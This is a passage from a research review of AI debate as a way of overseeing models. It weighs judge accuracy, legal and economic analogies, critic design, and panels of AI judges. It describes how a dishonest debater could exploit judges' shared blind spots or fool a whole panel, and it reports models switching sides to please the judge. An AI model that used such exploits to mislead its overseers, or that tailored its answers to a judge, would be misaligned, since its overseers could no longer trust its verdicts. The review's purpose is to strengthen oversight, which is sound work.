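To give the models something to correct, the researchers told them to adopt a true or a false general belief, which brought their average starting accuracy down to about 50%. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o (from 54% to 61%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50% to 60%), but not that of the other three large models. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been told to adopt, and with the false one its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. These results are probably weak evidence about belief, because the prompt told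 each model to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that didn't revise its perspective may have given more weight to the first instruction.

Panels of AI judges were no more reliable. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models and given different personas. Because these judges differed in both model and persona, the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

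Rahman and colleagues found that giving AI judges human-like personas raised their accuracy after debate from 70% to 78.5%, so such instructions don't always lower accuracy. The personas were based on the real participants' backgrounds and opinions about COVID-19, and may have let the model use more of its knowledge.

### Do the two 2026 experiments conflict?

These two experiments measured different things, though their titles suggest opposite findings, one that human judgment compromises debate and the other that debate corrects human judgment. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared debates in which different sides used a trick. A debate can improve judges' answers on average and still leave the judges open to rhetoric.

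Judges were right 58% of the time after debate in one experiment and 52% in the other. The samples are small enough that chance could explain the difference, but the tasks also differed. An honest debater could remind a judge about Concorde, which many people have at least heard of, whereas a judge who hadn't read the detective story had nothing to compare the debaters' claims with.

A rough calculation shows how the two results could fit together. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, the effect of a trick is 0.366 in log-odds. The calculation assumes that this effect is the same in other debates. The table applies the effect to the accuracy people reached in three experiments, including Khan and colleagues' debates about stories the judges couldn't read.

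| Debates | Accuracy reported | If only the wrong side used a trick | If only the right side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar technology | 58% | 49% | 66% |
| COVID-19 claims | 70% | 62% | 77% |
| Hidden stories, with verified quotations | 88% | 84% | 91% |

On these assumptions, style decides the result when the evidence barely favours either side, but makes a difference of only a few points when judges can check a quotation. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which people rely less on surface cues when they can assess the arguments. The real effect in the bottom row might be even smaller, because those judges could better check what they heard.

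Style alone also doesn't favour the wrong side. Two copies of one model can write equally long speeches with equally impressive vocabulary, and if both do, much of the advantage should cancel out. Style becomes a serious problem if it helps the dishonest side more, perhaps because an honest debater has to use its words to present evidence. None of these experiments tested whether it does, but training a debater to win human verdicts would reward it for finding and exploiting any such advantage.

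A judge's false belief, unlike a persuasive style, can help only one side. If most judges think that supersonic passenger flight never worked, the debater who agrees with them starts ahead, and its opponent can't gain the same advantage without arguing for something false. In Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, the honest side won only 44% of the verdicts from people with the false belief. Developers can limit speech length and swap the speaking order, but they may not think to correct for a false belief they share with the judges.

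## What assigning a pro side and a con side does

Courts and companies also rely on judges who know less than the people informing them and have their own opinions. Many have one person argue for a decision and another argue against it. Suppose a venture-capital fund is considering investing in a start-up. Its investment committee asks one partner to argue for the deal and another to argue against it, whatever they privately think. The committee could instead have asked a single analyst for a balanced report. AI debate copies the two-partner arrangement, but some of the arrangement's benefits may depend on the partners being different people.

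### Two advocates or one analyst

The main economic case for advocates is that they search harder for arguments. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) models a decision maker who needs the arguments on both sides but can't observe how much effort anyone puts into finding them. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives a compact version of the model, which fits the investment committee well.

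The committee invests if it has proof of a major strength and no proof of a major weakness, rejects the deal in the opposite case, and waits if it has both kinds of proof or neither. Looking for one kind of proof takes £10,000 worth of effort and succeeds with probability x, which is 30% in this example. Nobody can forge or hide proof. A contract can tie pay to the committee's decision, but not to effort or to the evidence.

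If the analyst earns a bonus whenever the committee invests or rejects, the analyst has little reason to look for both strengths and weaknesses, because finding one of each would leave the committee waiting, just as finding nothing would. One search earns the bonus with probability x, here 30%, and two searches earn it with probability 2x(1 − x), or 42%. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to be about £83,000 to make that search worthwhile. On average, the fund then pays £35,000 for £20,000 worth of work. If x is 50% or more, the second search adds nothing, and no bonus tied to the decision will get the analyst to do both.

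Now suppose Nora earns a bonus only if the committee invests, and Tom only if it rejects. Each earns the bonus if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has probability x(1 − x), or 21%. A bonus of about £48,000 makes each search worthwhile, and the fund pays £20,000 on average, which just covers the work. Unlike the analyst's bonus, this arrangement still works when x is above 50%. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that also pay for information, and again finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

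A developer doesn't pay AI models salaries but has a similar problem when training them, because it can reward a verdict much more easily than it can measure how thoroughly a model searched. This is a good argument that rivalry brings out the facts. It doesn't show whether the committee can tell a sound objection from an unsound one, because all proof in the economic model is assumed to be genuine.

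Beniers and colleagues note that if Nora finds proof early, the best Tom can do is get the committee to wait. He will keep searching only if he earns something when it waits, but then he might also collect that money for doing nothing. The fund can save money by letting Nora search first and setting Tom's reward once it knows what she found. However, this either delays the decision or leaves less time for each search. Proposer-critic debate already has this order, so a developer could set the critic's reward based on what the proposer has shown.

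Even if advocates find more evidence, the committee may get a distorted picture of it. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares parties who each present their most favourable evidence with a neutral investigator who reports the average. The parties are better informed, but the investigator is unbiased, and neither system is always better. Suppose nine of the start-up's customers rate its product 8 out of 10 and one rates it 1. The analyst reports the average, 7.3. Nora quotes an 8 and Tom quotes the 1, and a committee that averages the two scores gets 4.5.

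### Experiments on legal procedure

Legal scholars call a procedure adversarial if the parties gather and present the evidence, and inquisitorial if the judge leads the investigation. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) shows that the adversarial procedure can be better even if an investigating arbitrator would be as well informed, on average, as the two parties. The advantage arises because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on the right party.

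As a simplified example, suppose the start-up is equally likely to be a good or a bad investment. Nora has known its founders for years, so if it is good, she finds proof 90% of the time. If it is bad, Tom finds proof 50% of the time. An analyst would find the truth 70% of the time in either case, the average of Nora's and Tom's rates.

When the analyst finds nothing, which happens 30% of the time, the committee can only guess. Half the guesses are wrong, so the committee makes the wrong decision in 15% of cases. When neither partner finds anything, the chance that the company is good falls to one in six, because Nora would probably have found proof if it were good. The committee should then reject the deal, and it is wrong only if the company is good and Nora missed the proof, which happens in 5% of cases.

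This advantage depends on one partner being better informed than the other. If Nora and Tom each found proof 70% of the time, the committee would learn nothing from their silence and would be wrong in 15% of cases, as with the analyst. Two copies of one model are also equally likely to find proof, unless one side of the question is easier to prove. In a debate about whether a program works, a single input that makes it fail would prove that it doesn't, so a good critic's failure to find one is evidence that the program works.

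People may not make such inferences, though. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested Shin's idea on cases where neither procedure had uncovered the decisive facts. The participants did not reason as Shin's theory assumes, and those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to divide the money at stake equally than those in the inquisitorial one.

Whether an adversarial or an inquisitorial procedure uncovers more facts seems to depend on what each party knows. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010) reports a series of experiments run over several years. The inquisitorial procedure revealed hidden facts and reached accurate decisions more efficiently when the parties' information was private. The adversarial procedure did better when what one party knew was correlated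 with what the other knew. This fits the economic models of disclosure, and it favours AI debate when both debaters have read the same document.

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker ran an influential series of laboratory experiments on legal procedure. They concluded that adversarial procedure was better at establishing facts and at countering a judge's bias. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), participants played lawyers gathering the facts of a case, and the researchers controlled how many of those facts favoured each party. Adversarial lawyers searched harder than neutral ones mainly when the first facts they found were bad for their client.

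That diligence is useful if the first facts were misleading, but it can also make a weak case look stronger than it is. Suppose there are 14 good reasons to reject the start-up and 10 to invest, and most searches would find 7 of the reasons to reject and 3 of the reasons to invest. If Tom stops at 7 because he is ahead, while Nora keeps searching until she has 6, the committee hears 7 reasons to reject and 6 to invest. A judge who treats those counts as a fair sample will underestimate how one-sided the evidence is.

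Courts have another reason to let the parties run their own cases. Lind's (1982) review of the research, *Psychology of Courtroom Procedure*, found that people in a dispute generally prefer the adversarial procedure and consider it fairer. Their view of the procedure matters when the losing party has to accept the verdict, but it isn't evidence that the verdict is right, and it gives an AI developer no reason to prefer debate.

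### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

In devil's advocacy, somebody criticises a plan because that is their assigned role. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that people made better decisions when they received a critique along with an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. It did not find a reliable benefit from dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also argues for a rival plan. These results are mildly encouraging for proposer-critic debate, where the critic only has to examine the answer it is given.

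A critic who sincerely disagrees may do even better than one assigned to disagree. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate and found that the sincere dissenter stimulated more and better thinking than any of them. But the experiment measured the ideas people produced, and a judge in an AI debate has to choose the correct answer, so better thinking might not lead to more accurate verdicts.

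Theory also gives a reason to expect sincere critics to work harder. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion. This difference gives the adviser more reason to gather evidence, partly because the adviser expects the evidence to change the decision maker's mind. However, the adviser also reveals less of what it finds. If Tom sincerely thinks the start-up will fail, he may phone more customers than an analyst with no opinion would, and then not mention the happy ones. Nora therefore still has to check for evidence Tom left out, even when he is sincere.

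### What an objection tells the judge

A sincere objection also gives the judge information that an assigned one doesn't. Suppose a model's answers are wrong half the time, and a critic who is free to agree objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, the critic objects to 40 wrong ones and 15 right ones. An objection therefore raises the probability that the answer is wrong from 50% to 40/55, or about 73%, before the judge even reads it. If the critic agrees, the probability falls to 10/45, or about 22%.

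Suppose a judge reviews 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong. A critic assigned to argue against every answer will object to all 100. The fact that the critic objected therefore leaves the probability that an answer is wrong at 50%, and only the content of the objection can help the judge.

| Chance of error beforehand | After a free critic objects | After a free critic agrees | After a critic who must object does so |
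|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 7% | 20% |
| 50% | 73% | 22% | 50% |
| 80% | 91% | 53% | 80% |

The top row shows the risk of rejecting every answer that a critic disputes. If the model is right 80% of the time, an answer is still more likely to be right than wrong after this critic objects to it.

What a critic says when required to object can be more useful than the opinion of a critic who is free to choose a side, if the judge can check the objection. Suppose Tom has to object to every deal, and each time he names a specific problem that the committee can check. If he says a large customer is about to leave, for example, the committee phones the customer. Such checks confirm a serious problem in 60% of bad deals and seem to confirm one in 15% of good deals. If a deal is equally likely to be good or bad before the check, a confirmed objection raises the probability that it is bad to 80%,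 and an unconfirmed one lowers it to 32%. If the committee can't check anything Tom says, it shouldn't change its estimate because he objected, since he objects to every deal.

A critic that must object has to keep looking for flaws, so it might find some in the 20% of wrong answers that the free critic in the example agrees with and has no reason to examine further. A developer can get both kinds of criticism by asking one copy of a model whether the answer is right and telling another to write the strongest objection it can. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree, so their objections could help the judge in both ways. But if training rewards a critic only for successful objections, it will probably learn to object to everything, and its objections will carry no more information than Tom's.

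A debater can raise suspicion without showing that anything is wrong. Tom might press Nora about what she has left out until the committee assumes she is hiding something. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a party who questions its opponent to persuade a court that the opponent withheld relevant information. They find that such questioning makes the court's decisions worse without appropriate safeguards. AI debate needs similar safeguards, because nearly every honest answer leaves something out.

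### Models that argue against their own opinion

A language model may not have sincere opinions for a debate to draw on. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chatbot that plays four critics with different roles to make users think harder, partly because models don't hold consistent beliefs. The paper gives sample conversations but doesn't test whether the critics improve anyone's reasoning.

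Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, tried to measure models' opinions and then had them argue both sides. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. They asked four models each question five times, took each model's most common answer as its opinion, and checked whether it stayed the same when the question was reworded. The experiment used only the 145 questions on which all four models passed this test.

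The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Carro and colleagues rated the debaters by their wins and losses, using a system like the one used for chess players. All four had higher ratings when they defended their own opinion than when they argued against it.

The researchers take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The evidence is weak, because the judge's own opinion could explain the same result. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, no matter which models were arguing. One of the dilemmas was whether a court judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go. All the models and the judge would presumably refuse, so a debater arguing against its own opinion was also defending the answer that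 the judge already rejected. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need questions on which the debaters and the judge disagree. Most of the dilemmas also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether sincere debaters make a judge more accurate.

Carro and colleagues then asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare pairs of arguments for opposite sides of the same question, each pair written by one model. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which argument matched the writer's opinion. It tended to rate the argument against that opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though the same models won more debates when defending what they believed. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they doubt that this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that an unpopular position needs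 more explaining. Either way, a judge shouldn't treat a polished argument as a sign that the debater believes it.

Letting models choose a side doesn't guarantee sincerity either. Before some debates, the researchers told the debater that the judge was someone who would disagree with it, such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice, and then asked which side it wanted to defend. Models often switched to the side that judge would favour. Without a description of the judge, they rarely abandoned their own opinion.

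A critic who is free to agree may respond according to what the judge seems to think. If Tom knows that the fund's founder loves the start-up, he may decide not to object, and the committee then learns about the founder's opinion instead of the company. Likewise, if an AI critic objects whenever it expects the judge to be sceptical, it will object to right and wrong answers equally often, so an objection won't change the probability that an answer is wrong. A developer should therefore ask for the critic's opinion without revealing the judge's.

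Speaking order also affected the verdicts. Each pair of models held 290 debates in which the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than the roughly 145 debates expected by chance. But Liu and colleagues' human judges seemed to favour the first speaker. Since the direction of the bias isn't predictable, a developer is better off having both debaters write at the same time, or holding the debate in both orders, than trying to correct for the bias afterwards.

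### Letting the two sides change their minds

When a debater may not concede, the judge learns nothing from its persistence, because it would have persisted anyway. A critic who must object has the same weakness. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a format in which both sides try to find the truth and may adopt each other's answer. The format is based on human mediation, where the mediator helps the parties reach agreement instead of choosing a winner.

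1. Two different models answer a question independently.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the specific premise or step that divides them.
3. Each says how confident it is, and keeps its answer or adopts the other one.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have had five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

Jiang and colleagues gave two pairs of models multiple-choice questions from three very difficult tests, mostly in science. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers kept 620 cases in which the two models in a pair disagreed and one was right. The judges in the main comparison were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

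| How the judge decides | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate in which neither model may concede | 49.2% |
| After reading two independent cases | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Judges scored higher with debate than alone, but a coin toss between the two proposed answers would have scored 50%, the result Brewer predicted for jurors facing two equally qualified experts. Letting the models reply to each other seems to have done harm, since judges did better when they read two cases written separately.

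Disagreement resolution improved on debate by 21.3 points with the GLM and Kimi pair, but by 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude. Overall, it did slightly worse than the simpler rule of always following the more accurate model in the pair, which would have scored 64.6%. A developer could apply that rule if earlier tests had shown which model was better, but the rule can't help when the two are copies of the same model.

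The judge also had very little to do. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 out of 607. The experiment therefore shows mainly how well two models can settle a disagreement between themselves. Jiang and colleagues give a formula that makes this clear. If T is the probability that the models agree on the right answer, D the probability that they never agree, and q the probability that the judge then picks the right side, the judge's accuracy is approximately

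T + D × q.

In a debate where neither side may concede, T is 0 and D is 1, so accuracy depends only on q. A judge that can't follow the arguments has a q of about 50%, so it does better with disagreement resolution whenever the models usually agree on the truth. A judge that can follow them may do better with debate, because it can catch some mistakes the models would have agreed on.

The results for judges of different strengths fit this explanation. With GPT-4o and Claude answering, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but debate beat it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. These are small differences from one pair of models, so they don't show how strong a judge needs to be for debate to work better.

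When the models agreed on a wrong answer, the judge had almost no chance of noticing. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. It probably explains their worst result, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. With GPT-4o and Claude answering, judges were right about 57% of the time after reading two independent cases but only 38% after disagreement resolution. When the models changed their answers, GPT-4o more often moved from wrong to right, while Claude more often moved from right to wrong.

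Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. They say that a dishonest model would be as much of a problem for debate as for disagreement resolution. But disagreement resolution looks more vulnerable, because a dishonest model only has to keep disagreeing until the honest one concedes, and the judge will then approve the result. In a debate, the other model would still be arguing for the other answer.

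### What two copies of a model lack

Nora and Tom differ from two AI debaters in ways that affect how much the committee can learn from them. Some of these differences favour Nora and Tom, but a developer can do several things with models that would be slow or impossible with people.

| | Two partners | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | They know different people and can make separate enquiries | They have the same training, though a developer can give them different documents |
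| Reputation | Colleagues remember who misled them | A new copy has no personal record, though a developer can keep one for the model |
| Lying | It can cost them their jobs | It costs them reward only if somebody discovers it |
| Resources | One may have more time or money | A developer can make them equal |
| Private opinion | It is hard to obtain once they have a role | A developer can ask a fresh copy |
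| Changing sides | It is slow, and they remember their old arguments | A developer can rerun the debate with the sides reversed |

Demougin and Deffains find in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that an adversarial system can produce unfair results because each party's wealth limits how much it can investigate. In AI debate, the two sides can be copies of the same model with the same word limit and computing power.

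Fresh copies also avoid a problem with asking people what they really think. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that people with an adversarial role in the legal system come to see the case in a way that suits that role. In an experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. After two weeks of arguing for the start-up, Nora may believe in it and be unable to give the committee a neutral opinion. A copy of a model that has not seen the debate or been assigned a side can't have this problem, although it still has whatever biases it learned in training.

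Penalties for lying are harder to reproduce. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models parties who can misrepresent evidence in their favour, but only at some loss to themselves. In debate, the developer has to impose that loss. It can take away reward when a program finds an invented quotation, or when a later investigation shows that a debater made a false claim. It can't penalise lies that nobody discovers, which are the ones most likely to mislead a weaker judge. Tom has to worry that the truth about the start-up will come out years later, when he still works at the fund, but a debater faces no later penalty unless the developer keeps checking old debates and uses the results in training.

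Separate sources are easier to provide, and each debater might find something the other had missed. But if a developer let one copy search scientific papers and the other search company records, neither could tell when its opponent was leaving out an unfavorable passage. The debaters' information would be private, and Block and colleagues found that the inquisitorial procedure worked better under that condition.

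## Whether more judges make the ranking reliable

A developer can run many copies of an AI judge, or show the same debate to a hundred people, and count the votes. How much this helps depends on why a single judge would have been wrong. Voting will probably correct a mistake that only one judge makes, such as misreading a sentence. But if most of the judges share a false belief, adding more votes only makes the wrong verdict look better supported.

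### What a reliable ranking is

A ranking may order two or more answers, or the debaters themselves. It is reliable if the verdicts it is based on meet four conditions.

- Correct: the judges pick the right side more often than chance on each kind of question, and not just on average.
- Consistent: the verdict stays the same when the debaters swap places or the developer rewords the instructions.
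- Calibrated: about 80% of the verdicts that judges give with 80% confidence are right.
- Coherent: judges who prefer Bali to Alaska and Alaska to Hawaii also prefer Bali to Hawaii.

A developer can check a judge's consistency and coherence without knowing any right answers, but a judge who always prefers beaches would pass both checks even when that preference leads to wrong answers.

Inconsistency limits a judge's accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports how often AI judges changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, did so on 32% of pairs, and stronger models from MiniMax did so on 12 to 15%. Each change means one of the two verdicts was wrong, so a judge that changes on 32% of pairs can't be right more than 84% of the time across both orders.

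The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small language models judge whether solutions to test questions were correct, and gave some of them six different sets of instructions. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87% to 77% when it was told to be lenient.

Debate tournaments could provide good evidence about human judges because several people often judge the same debate, but public datasets rarely record the speeches, evidence and decisions together. If a judge sides with the last speaker, we can't tell from the results alone whether the judge responded to the speaking order or to a good reply. The AI debate experiments don't settle this either, because speaking order had opposite effects in different experiments.

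### From verdicts to scores

When there are more than two answers or debaters, a developer has to combine verdicts on many different pairs. The usual way is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

The developer chooses the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same model on a logarithmic scale. If R = 400 × log₁₀ s, then

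P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead means winning 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every rating changes nothing.

Suppose Alaska is the better holiday, but Bali wins 70% of debates because most judges like beaches. Bali's rating will be about 147 points higher than Alaska's. After 100 debates, the developer knows Bali's win rate to within about 9 percentage points, and after 10,000 to within about 1. The extra debates make the rating more precise but don't correct for the judges' love of beaches, because the rating measures how often something wins with these judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) makes a similar point about models that train on their own verdicts, which may not match whether an answer is correct.

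The model also can't represent judges with incoherent preferences. Adding judges can make the group's preferences incoherent, even with only three judges who each have a sensible order of preference.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Bali | Alaska | Hawaii |
| Judge 2 | Alaska | Hawaii | Bali |
| Judge 3 | Hawaii | Bali | Alaska |

Two of the three prefer Bali to Alaska, two prefer Alaska to Hawaii, and two prefer Hawaii to Bali. The majority preferences form a cycle, and Bradley–Terry gives all three places the same score. This is Condorcet's paradox. It needs at least three options, so it can't affect a debate between two answers.

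### The jury theorem

Condorcet is better known for a more cheerful result. Suppose three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority is therefore right with probability

3p² − 2p³,

a formula that *Augur* (2026) uses in its analysis of panels of AI judges. If p is 60%, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If p is 45%, it is right only 42.5% of the time. As the number of judges grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

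Most real judges are better at some questions than at others. The last column of the table is for judges who are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half.

| Judges voting | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 45% of the time | Each right 90% on half the questions, 40% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% | 66% |
| 7 | 71% | 39% | 64% |
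| 25 | 85% | 31% | 58% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 51% |

A single judge in the last column is right 65% of the time, which is better than a single judge in the first. But a large jury of these judges would do little better than a coin toss, because it would get almost every question in the easy half right and almost every question in the hard half wrong. A developer who had measured only the 65% average would wrongly expect the jury to be nearly perfect. A reliable ranking therefore has to beat chance on each kind of question.

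The detective stories that Liu and colleagues used look like the case in the last column, since accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. A majority vote of three independent judges would have widened that range to about 20% to 81%.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

The theorem assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Errors are correlated if one judge being wrong makes another more likely to be wrong, which can happen even if the judges never talk to each other. The judges in the last column of the table vote separately, but their errors have a correlation of 0.27 because they all find the same questions hard.

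Suppose a panel has K judges, each wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. Laddha and colleagues give the variance of the panel's error as proportional to

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

Doubling the number of judges halves the variance if ρ is 0, but adding judges has no effect on it if ρ is 1. In general, K correlated judges give the same variance as K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones.

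| Average correlation | Three judges are worth | Nine judges are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | No limit |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel like the one in the third row. The bottom two rows are realistic for copies of one model. *When the Judge Changes* found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between votes from the same MiniMax model and 0.94 to 0.97 between votes from the same Qwen3 model. Predictions of the juries' accuracy were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points when they treated the votes as independent, but by less than one point when they allowed for the correlation. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their votes had been independent.

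Laddha and colleagues tested mixed juries on a much larger scale. Each judge received a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and classified the solution as correct or incorrect. Each made 64,824 such judgments. The researchers tried all ten possible panels of three from the five most accurate judges.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single judge (Phi-4) | 89.55% |
| Worst panel of three | 88.82% |
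| Best panel of three | 89.61% |
| Best panel, if its members' errors were independent | 96.8% |

The best panel gained 0.06 points, less than the margin of error, and needed three times as many verdicts. (The bottom row applies Condorcet's reasoning to the accuracy of that panel's members.) Some of the shared errors may come from the program that decided which solutions were correct. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that it may have misgraded a few, which would make every good judge look wrong on the same items. These judges also had the reference answer, so their task was much easier than judging a debate. Discussion didn't help them. After three judges criticised one another's verdicts, the best mixed panel scored 84.5%, which was 3.3 points below its strongest member working alone.

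Very different kinds of judge can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev, a specialised decision model, with general-purpose language models. On 82 of 83 questions where Jev was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer, though a few of these 82 cases may reflect errors in the answer key. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that AI judges share training data, model families and later training, so the same error could reach all of them in several ways.

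Long debates may make this worse. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that juries of AI models were less reliable at checking whether a text was supported by its sources when the text was longer and more complex.

### When unanimity is a warning

In standard jury models, each additional vote for a side is further evidence for it. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that this no longer holds if something might have captured the whole court. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where by tradition a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal.

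Suppose seven judges are each right 70% of the time, and Bali and Alaska are equally likely to be the right answer before the debate. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that Bob has found a trick that makes all seven vote for Bali, whether or not it is right.

| Vote for Bali | Chance that Bali is right, with no trick possible | Chance that Bali is right, if there may be a trick |
|---|---|---|
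| 4–3 | 70% | 70% |
| 5–2 | 93% | 93% |
| 6–1 | 99% | 99% |
| 7–0 | 99.7% | 63% |

Seven independent judges of this quality rarely all agree, even when Bali is right, so a unanimous vote is more likely to come from the trick than from all seven judging correctly on their own. One dissenting vote shows that the trick wasn't used, which makes the verdict much more trustworthy. These probabilities depend on how likely the trick is, and a trick that fooled only most of the judges would be harder to spot. But a developer who treats unanimous verdicts as the safest training data may be selecting the debates in which someone fooled the whole panel.

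### Juries against judge hacking

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata address this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. The jurors have to differ in what they get wrong, because a majority vote preserves a shared bias however many jurors there are.

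To see how diversity among judges could help, suppose each judge has a blind spot covering 20% of questions and is right 20% of the time inside it and 80% of the time outside it. Three judges may all share the same blind spot, or their blind spots may not overlap at all.

| | One judge | Three judges, same blind spot | Three judges, different blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 68% | 74% | 78% |
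| Questions in a blind spot | 20% | 10% | 70% |

Averaged over all questions, diversity adds only 4 points. The gain that matters more is in the bottom row, because a debater trained to win will steer towards questions the judges get wrong. Against three similar judges, the debater can find questions on which it wins 90% of the time. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider this worst case crucial, and an experiment that reports only average accuracy will miss it. If the three diverse judges also shared a fourth blind spot, the jury would be right only 10% of the time on those questions too.

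The evidence for diverse juries is still thin. Carro and colleagues found that diverse panels of seven gained from discussion, but they didn't test voting with diverse panels. Their debaters also argued for fixed statements, so they couldn't look for a blind spot. In panels of three copies of the same judge, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer 18% of the time. In diverse panels of three, they gave up right answers less often than wrong ones (19% versus 26%), but this reversal was statistically significant only in panels of seven.

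Choosing jurors with different blind spots requires knowing what those blind spots are. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of the human judgments that AI training depends on.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests a method that doesn't need this knowledge in advance. It assumes only that the judge is wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may describe a class of questions he thinks the judge gets wrong and replace the judge's answers to them, as long as the class is no larger than ε. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still succeed whichever questions of that share the judge got wrong.

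In the example of the 99 papers, 49 support Alice's claim and 17 others seem to support it because the judge doesn't recognise a faulty statistical test. No number of similar judges would catch this. But if ε is 5% and papers using that test make up less than 5% of all papers, Bob can reject all 17, which leaves Alice with 49 and no majority. The drawback is that an honest Alice with 66 sound papers can also lose, if a dishonest Bob finds a small class that contains 17 of them.

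The result depends on which questions count towards the 5%. If they are the 99 papers in this debate, Bob can reject only four, and Alice's false claim survives with 62. If they are all the questions people normally ask, he can reject the whole class, but the developer may not know what that wider collection contains. It's also unclear how to set ε. One suggestion in the discussion under the post is to estimate it by giving a sample of questions to larger, more expert teams. Failing that, a developer could raise ε until debates stop producing useful answers and then lower it slightly, though the reply proposing this describes it as less than ideal.

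### Stronger debaters and chains of judges

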